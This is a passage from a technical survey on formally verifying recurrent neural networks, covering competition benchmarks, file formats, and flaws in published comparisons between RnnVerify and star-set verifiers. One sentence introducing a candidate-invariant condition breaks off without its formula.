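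A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. A tool gets no extra points for finishing before the time limit. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, whatever the number of instances. The time limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours, although two benchmarks in 2026 had totals of 11.5 and 15 hours.

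### What the VNN-COMP benchmarks contain

The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances. Ladner and colleagues give the network type for 26 of them, which use fully connected networks, convolutional networks, networks with residual connections, and vision transformers. None of the 26 has a recurrent, LSTM, GRU or state-space layer.

The other four benchmarks have 50 instances each. Judging by their names, two are probably variants of ACAS Xu, a set of feed-forward networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The network type of the remaining two, `adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026` and `smart_turn_multimodal_2026`, is not clear from their names. Kaulen and colleagues list a network type for each of the 25 benchmarks of 2025, and none is recurrent. So no tool has a result on a recurrent network from the 2025 benchmarks, or from the 26 benchmarks of 2026 whose network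 types are known.

In their 2025 call for participation, the VNN-COMP organisers suggested that feed-forward and recurrent networks could have separate categories. Instead, participants' votes divide the benchmarks into two tracks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if at least one does. In both years every benchmark got at least one vote, so the participants did not vote out a recurrent one, and most likely nobody proposed one.

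Several benchmarks concern sequences, but their proposers turned each sequence into an input of fixed size. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that use sensor readings at consecutive times to estimate how long an aircraft component will last. An RNN could process the readings one at a time, but these networks are convolutional and take the whole window at once, as 400 to 800 numbers. In safeNLP, which concerns chatbot safety, a language model first converts each sentence into a vector. The tools then check only a small classifier with 30 inputs, not the language model, which handles word order.

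Another benchmark, cersyve, comes close to testing safety over an unbounded number of steps. Its networks combine a control system's dynamics, its controller and a safety certificate. One of the properties to verify is that no step leaves the set of states the certificate marks as safe. The same one-step check proves an invariant for an RNN. The systems have between two and six state variables.

### Could a recurrent network enter as it is?

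A proposer could unroll an RNN for a fixed number of steps and submit the result as a feed-forward network. The result would not be too large to submit. When unrolled over 20 steps, the largest single-layer speaker-recognition network from the star-set experiments has 800 inputs and 320 ReLUs, including those in its feed-forward layers. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each but only five inputs, and the largest Collins Aerospace network has about 800 inputs.

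Other proposers have already reshaped their problems to fit the tools. One benchmark uses two-level lattice networks, which have several parallel computation paths. Many tools accept only fully connected networks, so the proposer, James Ferlez, stacked the paths into a single fully connected network with many zero weights. An unrolled RNN has a similar problem because each input enters at a different step. The constructions in RNSVerify solve it similarly, by carrying later inputs through the earlier layers.

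The alternative is to keep the recurrence in the file. ONNX has operators named RNN, GRU and LSTM, each of which processes a whole sequence, and general operators named Loop and Scan, which repeat part of the graph. Three of the 13 tools in 2026 support recurrent networks, according to their developers: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV, which came first, third and fifth in the regular track. However, these statements are about architectures, not ONNX operators, so a tool could still need an unrolled file. Anyone preparing a benchmark should first try each tool on a small file that contains the operator they plan to use.

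Variable sequence length could also cause problems, because a graph that handles sequences of any length may need operators whose output shape depends on the input, such as dynamic slicing. Agate, another entrant, supports most common ONNX operators but not these, according to its developer.

Unrolling does not remove the products in LSTM and GRU cells. The vision transformers in the competition contain similar products, since attention also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Eight of the 13 tools were entered in the vision-transformer benchmark, so several probably have some way of bounding products. But the experiments with POPQORN and PROVER showed that such bounds may not stay tight over many time steps.

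### What VNN-LIB can express

The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. It also could not express properties involving several applications of the same network. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, on 14 December 2025. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, stricter types and nonlinear operations, and it lets a property refer to several networks. In 2026 every benchmark in the regular track had a version in the new format.

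Repeated application matters for RNNs because an instance could then contain the network for a single step and a property that applies it ten times, with each output state becoming the next input state. The ONNX file would be small and have no loop, and a tool could verify the instance with or without unrolling the network. Each sequence length would still need its own property. None of the new features Ladner and colleagues describe covers sequences of variable length or an unspecified number of repetitions.

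An unbounded claim can still enter the competition if the proposer supplies a candidate invariant. For the one-neuron network and the interval $[0, 2]$, the instance has an old state $h$ between 0 and 2, an input $x$ between −1 and 1, and the condition

This example would also be a poor instance under the 2026 rules. A state of 2 and an input of 1 lead to exactly 2, which is inside the interval. To allow for rounding, the organisers award full points for a counterexample whose output misses the required range by at most $10^{-4}$, so a tool that answers "sat" with these values and a tool that proves "unsat" would both get 10 points. The interval $[0, 2.1]$ avoids this, because one step leads to at most 2.05.

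### Why a tool team might or might not want one

A tool gains few points by supporting recurrent networks. The 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track were worth at most 2,400 points, so one recurrent benchmark would add about 4 per cent. The new code could also produce wrong answers, which carry a heavy penalty. A recurrent benchmark would need votes from half of the participants to enter the regular track, and most of their tools do not claim to support RNNs, so the extended track is a more realistic place for it.

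The existing benchmarks are becoming too easy for the best tools. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 94 per cent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that first looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds, solved 46 per cent. Ladner and colleagues hope for harder benchmarks next time.

Programming may also be less of an obstacle than it was. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 instances solved, and its two developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. But they could build on well-documented methods for feed-forward networks, so a recurrent verifier might take longer to write.

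### Feedback loops in ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP is part of a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, which change smoothly over time and, if hybrid, can also switch between modes. Its category for neural controllers started in 2019. The *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* and the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) both give feed-forward controllers as their example. Five tools took part in 2025, and all but NNV returned in 2026 and ran on the same 12 benchmarks. The competition does not rank the tools.

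Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, define the systems by

$$\dot{x}(t) = f(x(t), u(x, t)),$$

where $x$ is the state of the controlled object, or plant, and $u$ is the output of a feed-forward network that reads this state at regular intervals. The loop as a whole has memory, because the plant's position and speed depend on earlier actions. The network has none. If the plant is in the same state at two different times, the network gives the same output both times.

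A recurrent controller could give different outputs for the same observation, since its hidden state also depends on earlier observations. A verifier would then have to track which plant states and hidden states can occur together. The largest plants in the competition have 12 state variables, so with a recurrent controller of 100 units, the combined state would have 112.

The two cases are still closely related. As the second section explained, a feed-forward network in a loop with a trivial plant amounts to an RNN without inputs. Tools for feedback loops also face errors that build up over time, as these results from 2026 show:

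| Benchmark | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 50 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Pole on a cart | 500 | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown | no result |

On the docking problem, CORA's simulated runs look stable, but the computed reachable set grows out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the nonlinear safety condition. For the pole on a cart, they point to the high frequency of control steps, which can loosen the bounds. They also describe the networks as fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

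The fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as acting continuously instead of at regular intervals. It refuted the claim about a single pendulum that the other three tools proved. Both results can be right because they concern different systems. For a problem about controlling a rotating body, the results table shows that immrax refuted the claim, but according to the text, it proved the claim.

One of the 12 benchmarks, VerticalCAS, has a controller with a little memory. The controller advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It consists of nine feed-forward networks, one for each possible piece of advice. The advice given at one step determines which network runs at the next, so the controller stores one of nine values between steps. CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in support for this, so their teams wrote special algorithms. CROWN-Reach bounds the network's outputs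 at each step and checks that only one piece of advice is possible.

The teams also simplified the pilot's behavior. In the original problem, the pilot may choose among up to three accelerations at each of ten steps, which allows up to 59,049 combinations. The teams instead assumed that the pilot always takes the middle value or always takes the worst. With the middle value, all three tools proved safety for the two slower initial descents and refuted it for the two faster ones, in less than half a second each. Checking the remembered values one by one is feasible because there are only nine, whereas a hidden state of real numbers has too many possible values to enumerate.

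ARCH-COMP has no standard format comparable to VNN-LIB. The organisers distribute the plants as program code, such as MATLAB functions, and the properties as plain text. Sasaki and colleagues say such a format could make it easier for new tools to join.

### A proposal from 2018

Musau and Johnson (2018) proposed recurrent benchmarks to the ARCH workshop in *Verification of Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks (Benchmark Proposal)*, a year before the neural-controller category began. They wrote that they knew of no verification method for recurrent networks. Johnson later became a general chair of VNN-COMP and a co-author of the ARCH-COMP report.

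Their networks have no separate time steps. The state $u$ changes continuously according to

$$\dot{u} = -\frac{u}{\tau} + W f(u + \theta) + I(t),$$

where $\tau$ controls how fast a neuron's value decays, $\theta$ is a bias and $I$ is the input. Methods that compute one reachable set per step do not apply directly. A verifier has to enclose the solutions of a differential equation at every moment.

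The first problem is a network without inputs that imitates a fixed-point attractor, a system in which every path leads to the same point. The system is $\dot{x} = -0.2x$, $\dot{y} = -0.3y$, and the network has three hidden and two output neurons with tanh activation. In simulations from 100 starting points, the network's path was never more than 0.01 from the true one. The second problem is a network of five neurons that imitates a damped pendulum driven by an outside force. Its largest deviation in simulation was about 0.002.

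Musau and Johnson tried to compute reachable sets with Flow\* and C2E2, two tools for nonlinear differential equations, but neither could handle the networks. They also didn't specify an unsafe set, so their proposal includes no claims to prove about the systems. One could add a claim such as "from any start in the square between −1 and 1, the output is within 0.05 of the origin after 20 seconds". The true system would be within 0.02 of the origin by then, so the simulations suggest that the claim holds.

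Anyone who wants to use the first problem should not copy the weights from the paper. The output $q$ of that network follows $\dot{q} = A \tanh(Bq + \theta)$, apart from a negligible decay, so near the origin it behaves like $\dot{q} = AB\,q$. To imitate the target, $AB$ should have values close to −0.2 and −0.3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The printed matrices give

$$AB \approx \begin{pmatrix} -2.66 & 1.60 \\ 0.77 & 0.76 \end{pmatrix},$$

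which has an eigenvalue of about 1.09. Almost every path that starts near the origin would therefore move away from it. The simulations behaved correctly, so the mistake is probably in the printed $B$. Its second and third rows are identical, and both repeat two entries of $A$. For the pendulum network, the paper gives neither $\tau$ nor the activation function. Musau and Johnson also published model files for both problems, which are the better source.

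Neither problem is among the 12 benchmarks that ARCH-COMP used in 2025 and 2026. Tools have improved since 2018, though. NNV's developers now say it can analyse neural ordinary differential equations, which include continuous-time RNNs without inputs.

### Test problems in the research papers

Researchers who want to test a verifier for RNNs therefore have to take problems from earlier papers or create their own. Many papers start from a public dataset, but the data alone do not define a test problem, because training affects how hard a network is to verify. For example, ARCH-COMP's navigation benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture and task, one with standard training and one trained for robustness. CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. To repeat an experiment, a researcher needs the trained weights as well as the exact properties.

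The table lists the main test problems from the papers, with the data or model behind each. Unit counts are per recurrent layer.

| Source | Task | Network | Steps | Property | Data or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musau and Johnson | Imitate an attractor and a pendulum | Continuous-time, 5 neurons each | Continuous, 20 to 40 s of training data | None stated | Published model files |
| Akintunde and colleagues | Balance a pendulum | ReLU, 16 units | 1–8 | Limited lean after $n$ steps | Simulation |
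| Ko and colleagues | Recognise digits | Plain RNN and LSTM, 32 units | 4–14 | Local robustness | MNIST |
| Jacoby, Barrett and Katz; Tran and colleagues | Recognise speakers | ReLU, 1 or 2 layers of 2–8 units | 2–20 | Local robustness | Speech recordings |
| Zhang, Shinn and colleagues | Judge the direction of moving dots | ReLU, 7 units | 110 | Correct decision; resistance to one contrary sample | Simulated evidence |
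| Ryou and colleagues | Recognise spoken digits | LSTM | About 15 | Local robustness | Speech recordings |
| Khmelnitsky and colleagues | Imitate finite automata | LSTM | Any | No forbidden word accepted | Random automata |
| Liang and colleagues | None (random weights) | Five small networks | 3 or 6 | Temporal logic, such as rising inputs | Random weights |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Control agents | ReLU, 2 layers of 32 units | Up to 10 in the timed tests | Temporal logic | Simulation |
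| Hamelbeck and Schiffer | Predict water levels in tanks | tanh, size not stated | 1–100 | Lipschitz bound | Tank model |
| *StarV* | Recognise digits | LSTM and GRU | 2 | Local robustness | Handwritten digits |
| Lin and Hong | Classify small photographs | ReLU and tanh, 16–64 units | 8–32 | Local robustness | CIFAR10 |
| Lin and Hong | Classify pen strokes | ReLU and tanh, 16–128 units | 30–45 | Local robustness | Pen-stroke recordings |
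| Zhang and Xu | Imitate two carts and their controller | ReLU, 4 and 8 units | 4 updates | Forward and backward reachable sets | Simulation |

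## What goes wrong when verifiers are compared without known answers?

The speaker-recognition networks are the only test problems in the table above that two research groups used. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz used them in 2020 to test RnnVerify, which searches for invariants, and Tran and colleagues used them in 2023 to test star sets. The two groups report contradictory verdicts on the same network. Neither group had an independent list of correct answers, so at least one set of verdicts may be wrong in a way that readers can't detect from the published numbers.

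### The networks and the claims

For *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz trained six networks to distinguish 20 speakers from VCTK, a University of Edinburgh collection of English speech recordings. Each network reads 40 numbers per step and outputs one score per speaker. Both groups name the networks by their recurrent layers, so N4,4 has two layers of four units and N8,0 has one layer of eight.

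When unrolled over 20 steps, N2,0 has 40 recurrent ReLUs, compared with 160 in its five feed-forward layers. Even in the largest networks, only half of the unrolled ReLUs are recurrent, so the results depend heavily on how well a tool handles feed-forward layers.

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz randomly generated the 25 vectors that the test sequences repeat, so the inputs are not speech. Both papers call the network's original answer the "ground truth" label, although a random vector has no correct speaker.

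Jacoby, Barrett and Katz also trained a seventh, smaller network with a single hidden layer, because RNSVerify, the unrolling tool, could not process the others for technical reasons. On this network, RnnVerify and RNSVerify both reported every claim as proved, so RnnVerify's reported advantage was speed. That advantage grew with the horizon and was greatest in the 180-step test, which RNSVerify failed to finish in a day. Only RnnVerify ran on the six larger networks, so its proofs there could not be checked against a second tool's results.

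### Counterexamples to proved claims

Tran and colleagues ran their exact star method on the small network and found input sequences that change the network's answer. The table shows their verdict counts at the four horizons for which they report results. The last column shows how many of the refuted claims had a reachable output set consisting of a single star.

| Steps | Proved by RnnVerify | Proved by exact stars | Refuted by exact stars | Refuted, single star |
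|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 25 | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| 15 | 25 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 25 | 13 | 12 | 2 |

Fewer claims are refuted at 15 steps than at 10. This can happen even when the verifier is correct, because each horizon has its own original answer and its own claim about the last step. The eighth input, for example, is not robust at 5 steps but is robust at 10, 15 and 20.

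Tran and colleagues then raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1 and ran RnnVerify again. It still reported that the network was robust for all 25 inputs.

### What could explain the contradiction

Both tools could be right if they checked different claims. RnnVerify checks only whether the label with the second-highest score can overtake the winner. Tran and colleagues define robustness as keeping the same label, so it fails if any of the other 19 labels can overtake the winner. Suppose the top three scores are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the permitted changes can raise the second by at most 0.05 and the third by 0.3. RnnVerify's claim is then true, but the network is not robust. In the one counterexample set that Tran and colleagues plot, speaker 10 can replace speaker 1. They don't say whether speaker 10 had the second-highest score.

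This explanation has trouble with the second experiment. Let $g_2$ and $g_3$ be the winner's lead over the runner-up and over some lower-ranked label, so $g_2 \le g_3$. Let $s_2$ and $s_3$ be the most that each lead can shrink when every input number may change by up to 1. If the scores respond roughly linearly, a violation by the lower label at 0.01 means $0.01\,s_3 \ge g_3$, and no violation by the runner-up at 1 means $s_2 < g_2$. Together these give

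$$s_3 \;\ge\; 100\,g_3 \;\ge\; 100\,g_2 \;>\; 100\,s_2.$$

For a difference in the claims to explain everything, the lower label would have to be more than a hundred times as sensitive as the runner-up, and something similar would have to hold for each of the 12 inputs refuted at 20 steps. This is unlikely, although the estimate is rough because ReLU networks are not linear over such a wide range.

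A fault in RnnVerify could explain the results of both experiments. The method is sound on paper, so the fault would be in the program. The solvers' numerical instability alone is unlikely to produce 25 proofs out of 25 at a perturbation of 1, but contradictory constraints could. Suppose a programming error makes a query about the one-neuron network require an input that is both at most 1 and at least 2. No such input exists, so the solver finds no violation, and the tool reports any claim as proved, however wide the input set. Tran and colleagues report the behavior but not its cause.

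The result at a perturbation of 1 is also suspicious even without a comparison to star sets, because widening the input set makes a claim harder to prove, especially with loose bounds like RnnVerify's. On N8,0, RnnVerify proved only 2 of 25 claims at 5 steps, even at a perturbation of 0.01.

The star tool could also be wrong. RnnVerify reads networks in TensorFlow format, and another tool has to load the same weights and apply them in the same way. The 2020 paper describes an output layer with no activation function, whereas Tran and colleagues describe one with 20 ReLUs. If they did add ReLUs, every negative score would become 0, which could create ties between labels. This would matter only where the winning score can fall to 0. Tran and colleagues point out that their approximate method returned "unknown" wherever the exact one found a violation, but a mistake in loading the network would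 affect both methods.

RNSVerify could have helped here, because it is an exact method and its verdicts agreed with RnnVerify's in 2020. That agreement may mean that the runner-up cannot overtake the winner, or that both tools were given the same faulty query. Tran and colleagues also ran RNSVerify, but they report only its running time.

Six of the refuted claims in the table are easy to check without any verifier. When the output set is a single star, the lead $d$ of the winning label over another is a linear function of the inputs. Its smallest value is

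$$d - 0.01\,\|\nabla d\|_1,$$

where $\nabla d$ is the gradient with respect to all the input numbers, 800 of them at 20 steps. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, and its signs give the worst sequence. Running that sequence through the original network would show whether the answer changes and which label takes over. Tran and colleagues print no input sequence, but the networks, inputs and code of the 2020 paper are public.

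The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that RnnVerify's program has a fault. Later work doesn't always mention this possibility. In 2026, Zhang and Xu cite both papers and say that invariant inference may give inconclusive results, but not that it may have given wrong ones. Even the introduction of the 2023 paper mentions only inconclusive results as the weakness of invariants, although its experiments section reports the counterexamples.

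### Why the totals mislead

Tran and colleagues then compared the number of proofs on the six larger networks, though they noted concerns about RnnVerify's results. They credited RnnVerify with 2,191 proofs out of 2,850, between the star method's 2,463 without relaxation and 1,978 with full relaxation.

Those totals count every "proved" as a success, which is reasonable if all the tools are sound, but an unsound tool can raise its total by reporting false claims as proved. On N2,0 and N2,2, RnnVerify proved all 950 claims, while the star method proved 791 without relaxation. Either the star method was too coarse to prove the remaining 159, or some of them are false and "unknown" was the right answer. Tran and colleagues ran the exact method only on the small network, so their results don't settle these cases. Neither RnnVerify nor the approximate star method can refute a claim, so neither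 could contradict a false proof by the other.

If the star method checked all 19 rival labels, as its definition of robustness requires, it also had the harder task. In that case, its 2,463 proofs would establish more than the same number from RnnVerify.

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so the missing answers could greatly change a tool's score. If the 12 counterexamples at 20 steps are valid and apply to RnnVerify's claims, 12 of its 25 proofs on the small network are wrong, and the 25 together would score $13 \times 10 - 12 \times 150 = -1{,}670$ points. A tool that returned "unknown" every time would score 0.

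The total of 2,191 is also wrong as arithmetic. Tran and colleagues print RnnVerify's results for five of the six networks at every horizon, and they say it proved everything on the sixth, N2,2. These figures add up to 1,918, almost exactly the 1,919 that Jacoby, Barrett and Katz had reported. The mistake lies in the four largest networks:

| Method | Printed total, four largest networks | Sum of the printed results |
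|---|---|---|
| RnnVerify | 1,241 | 968 |
| Stars, no relaxation | 1,672 | 1,666 |
| Stars, full relaxation | 1,277 | 1,252 |

The slip makes the star method look worse against RnnVerify. On these four networks, Tran and colleagues claim that the star method gives 35 per cent more proofs than RnnVerify when it uses no relaxation, and 3 per cent more when it uses full relaxation. The sums give gains of 72 and 29 per cent. Over all six networks, the printed totals put the star method with full relaxation about 10 per cent behind RnnVerify, but using 1,918 as RnnVerify's total puts it 3 per cent ahead.

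Tran and colleagues ran RnnVerify again on their own computer, and the close match between 1,918 and 1,919 shows that its counts are reproducible. The proofs could still be wrong, because running the same program again repeats any error in it.

### Why the speed-ups mislead

The abstract of the 2023 paper says the approximate method is 100 to 5,000 times faster than the state of the art. These are the results at 20 steps without relaxation, with the number of claims proved out of 25 and the average time per claim:

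| Network | RnnVerify | Stars, no relaxation | Speed of the star method |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2,0 | 25 (4.98 s) | 23 (0.08 s) | 66 times faster |
| N2,2 | 25 (8.31 s) | 9 (91.68 s) | 11 times slower |
| N4,0 | 12 (150.75 s) | 25 (0.13 s) | 1,120 times faster |
| N4,2 | 15 (14.07 s) | 18 (14.28 s) | about equal |
| N4,4 | 8 (2.61 s) | 21 (509.02 s) | 195 times slower |
| N8,0 | 2 (14.37 s) | 17 (10.60 s) | 1.4 times faster |

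On N4,4, the unrelaxed star method is slower than RnnVerify at every horizon from 9 steps on. Full relaxation is always faster than RnnVerify, but on this network it is only 6 to 36 times faster from 7 steps on. The largest speedup in the printed results is 4,981 times, for full relaxation on N4,0 at 19 steps.

An average time also mixes proofs with failed attempts. On N4,4, RnnVerify's average falls from 23 seconds at 4 steps to less than 1 second at 7, while its proofs fall from 25 to 8. The average most likely drops because RnnVerify fails sooner, not because it proves claims faster. On N4,0, failed attempts may instead raise the average. At 19 steps, RnnVerify takes 271 seconds on average and proves 12 claims, while the unrelaxed star method takes 0.12 seconds and proves 24. Part of this difference in time may reflect how many attempts RnnVerify was allowed before it gave up.

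Tran and colleagues claim that the exact star method is ten times as fast as RNSVerify at 20 steps on the small network, based on average times over 25 inputs. The exact method's average is 24.8 seconds, but its median is 0.18 seconds. A single input accounts for 61 per cent of the total time, and without it the average would be 10.1 seconds. Tran and colleagues give no times for RNSVerify on individual inputs, so it is unclear whether the same inputs are hard for both methods or whether the speedup holds for a typical input.

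Times from different papers are even less comparable. RnnVerify took an average of 71 seconds for N8,0 at 20 steps in the 2020 paper and 14 seconds in the rerun. For N2,0 it took 8.6 and 5.0 seconds, so no single correction for the faster computer would fit both networks.

### Who has compared with whom

The table gives the main comparisons published since 2019, in rough order of publication. Many other results in these papers have no outside baseline.

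| Work | Compared with | Networks | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues (RNSVerify) | Two unrolling constructions of their own | Pendulum controller | Time |
| Ko and colleagues (POPQORN) | An attack | RNNs and LSTMs that read digits | Certified radius |
| Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (RnnVerify) | RNSVerify | Small speaker network | Time |
| Ryou and colleagues (PROVER) | POPQORN | LSTM that reads digits | Certified radius, time |
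| Zhang and colleagues | NNV, SPACER | Moving-dots network | Claims settled, time |
| Khmelnitsky and colleagues | Random testing; learning an automaton first | LSTMs that imitate automata | Violations found, time |
| Tran and colleagues | RNSVerify, RnnVerify | Speaker networks | Claims proved, time |
| Hosseini and colleagues | RNSVerify | Agents with two layers of 32 units | Time |
| Hamelbeck and Schiffer | Gradient search, random testing | Water-tank models | Largest ratio of output to input change |
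| *StarV* | POPQORN, auto_LiRPA | LSTM and GRU that read digits | Images proved robust |
| Lin and Hong | POPQORN's bounds without splitting | Photographs, pen strokes, digits | Samples recovered |
| Zhang and Xu | Exact and relaxed versions of their own method | Two control loops | Size of the reachable set |

Most comparisons between verifiers use one of two tools published in 2019 as a baseline. Three later papers use RNSVerify, and three others use POPQORN or its bounds. The first group consists of reachability tools, which compute or enclose the network's states and can check many kinds of claims. The second consists mainly of robustness certifiers, which bound the scores around one input sequence. In the table, only the experiments on *StarV* compare the two kinds of tool, testing star sets against linear bounds. Star sets did better, but the sequences had only two steps.

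The citations show a similar split. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz describe POPQORN as tailored to one kind of property and do not run it, although all 2,850 of their claims are of that kind. Tran and colleagues cite POPQORN's paper only as evidence that small changes can fool an RNN. They list PROVER, which propagates linear bounds, among the invariant methods, and they run neither POPQORN nor PROVER.

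The split remains in 2026. Zhang and Xu review unrolling, invariants and star sets but no certifier designed for RNNs. Lin and Hong review the certifiers, mention star sets in half a sentence, and omit RNSVerify and RnnVerify. Their reference for the 2023 star-set paper lists different authors and the year 2020, which makes the paper harder to find.

The two groups overlap more in their mathematics than in their experiments, so a comparison would not have to connect two unrelated theories. Zhang and Xu use CROWN, a linear-bound method developed for feed-forward networks, to identify unstable ReLUs before building their exact sets. The star method's triangle relaxation has the same upper line as POPQORN's bounds for ReLU.

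### What the split leaves open

The two groups also measure different things. Reachability papers usually report how many claims a tool settles and how long it takes. Certifiers report a certified radius, or the share of samples certified at a given radius. Even the same $\epsilon$ may describe different input sets. In the speaker tests, each of the 40 input numbers may change by up to $\epsilon$. Lin and Hong limit the straight-line length of the whole change at each step to $\epsilon$. With 40 inputs and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the first rule allows changes of length up to $0.01 \times \sqrt{40}$, or about 0.063. A proof for the second rule at 0.01 doesn't cover most of the changes allowed by the first.

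An attack can test a certifier, because if it succeeds within a certified radius, the proof is false. Ko and colleagues ran an attack, and their published averages show no sign of a false proof, although a weak attack can miss one. The speaker comparison lacked this safeguard, as neither of the speaker papers reports an attack on the six larger networks.

Tools can't be ranked by their speedups over a shared baseline, RNSVerify, because its own performance varies too much from one problem to the next. The exact star method was ten times as fast as RNSVerify, and the recursive encoding of Hosseini and colleagues was also faster. RNSVerify handled 20 steps on the small speaker network, but it timed out at six steps or more when Hosseini and colleagues ran it on their agents. A large gain over RNSVerify may therefore come from a fast new method or from a problem poorly suited to unrolling.

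Proof counts from separate comparisons can't be combined to rank verifiers. *StarV* proved more images robust than POPQORN, and so did PROVER on the same kind of data, but the two comparisons used different networks and horizons. For longer sequences, published results do not show whether star sets prove more than PROVER's adjusted planes, or whether splitting neurons as Lin and Hong do would beat both. On N8,0 at 20 steps, the unrelaxed star method left 8 of 25 claims open. Another certifier might prove some of them and an attack might refute others, but the counts in the 2023 paper do not show how many fall into each group.

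## What would a fair comparison require?

Even the organisers of VNN-COMP usually don't know the right answers to their instances. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, every "proved" verdict earns full points, even if it is wrong. Ladner and colleagues report the 2026 results for 200 claims about vision transformers. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT may have a better method or a fault, and it is impossible to tell which from the results. In 2023 another verifier, Marabou, also reported a proof for every claim in this benchmark, and its results turned out to be unsound.

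### Planting a counterexample

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built robustness claims they knew to be false. They generated random inputs and, for half of them, picked a nearby point that the network had to misclassify. They then trained the network to misclassify each chosen point, but only by a narrow margin. During the same training, they repeatedly attacked the network and corrected it wherever an attack succeeded, so that the remaining points kept the right label.

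The two goals conflict, and correcting one weakness can bring back an earlier one. Zhou and colleagues therefore used the results of the last 300 rounds of attacks in training. When they used only the latest round, none of the planted points stayed hidden.

They then attacked the finished networks much harder and discarded every planted point that an attack found. Of 260 points in 26 networks, 206 remained. If a verifier reports "proved" on one of these instances, we know it is wrong without needing a second verifier.

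Three established tools gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on networks with average pooling, because both use a library whose code was correct only when the pooling window moves by its own width. Anyone who compared only these two tools would have mistaken their agreement for confirmation. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs on a tanh network and two vision transformers, and its developers could only guess why.

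This test can miss small faults. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into two tools by shrinking the bounds the tools compute. Depending on the network, they had to shrink the bounds by 26 to 50 per cent before a tool gave its first false proof.

None of the 26 networks is recurrent. The training method needs only gradients, so it should also work for an RNN if a sequence is planted instead of a point, but Zhou and colleagues did not try this. Planting also produces only false claims, and nobody knows the answers to the ordinary instances mixed in with them, so the test can't show which "unknown" verdicts are missed proofs.

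### Answers that follow from a formula

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP consists of claims already known to be true or false. It translates logical formulas into networks, much as Sälzer and Lange do in their hardness proof. Fifty of the formulas are satisfiable and fifty are not, so half of the claims are false and half are true.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) sets a small precedent for recurrent networks. It presents 912 C programs with known verdicts for testing software verifiers, and 80 of them contain Hopfield networks, an early kind of RNN that can restore a damaged pattern. According to *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the collection, these networks run for one to four iterations. On average, eight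 verifiers were right on 11 per cent of the 912 programs and wrong on 3 per cent, so about one definite verdict in five was wrong.

Their weights come from the stored patterns by a formula, not from training. With one pattern $p$, whose entries are all 1 or −1, the weight matrix is $pp^\top$ and an update gives

$$\mathrm{sign}(pp^\top x) = p \quad \text{whenever } p \cdot x > 0.$$

The network restores the pattern if fewer than half of the entries are wrong, and anyone can write true and false claims about it.

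The correct answer for the one-neuron network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ is known at every horizon. The threshold 1.9 is safe at horizon 4 and unsafe at horizon 5, while 2 is always safe. With a recurrent weight $a$ between 0 and 1 and inputs between $-b$ and $b$, the largest value after $t$ steps is $b(1-a^t)/(1-a)$, so a benchmark designer can choose the step at which the answer changes.

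A tool's developer could easily recognise such a network, but a designer can disguise it. In a ReLU network, multiply the state of each unit $i$ by a positive number $d_i$ and adjust the weights to match:

$$W'_{ij} = \frac{d_i}{d_j} W_{ij}, \qquad U'_{ik} = d_i U_{ik}, \qquad b'_i = d_i b_i, \qquad V'_{ki} = \frac{V_{ki}}{d_i}.$$

A ReLU network's hidden units can each be multiplied by a positive factor $d_i$, with the weights and biases adjusted to compensate. The outputs stay the same for every input sequence because $\mathrm{ReLU}(dz) = d\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for positive $d$. With $d = (10, 1)$, for example, a recurrent weight of 0.2 from the second unit to the first becomes 2, and a weight of 0.1 from the first to the second becomes 0.01. If every $d_i$ is a power of two, the rounding errors also match, barring overflow and underflow. A tool that gives contradictory verdicts on the original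 and rescaled networks has a fault. For tanh networks, a designer can only reorder units or flip their signs.

One neuron is too easy for ranking tools, because plain intervals bound it exactly. The two-neuron networks from the section on numerical bounds are harder for particular methods, and their answers are just as certain:

| Network | Claim | Answer | An approach that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
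| One neuron | Stays below 1.9 for 4 steps | True | RnnVerify's linear bounds |
| One neuron | Stays below 1.9 for 5 steps | False | Random testing |
| One neuron | Stays below 2.1 at every step | True | Unrolling |
| Rotating pair | Stays within 0.002 of (2, 2) in each entry for 100 steps | True | Intervals |
| Signed number in two neurons | Output stays below 1.1 at every step | True | Parallel linear bounds |

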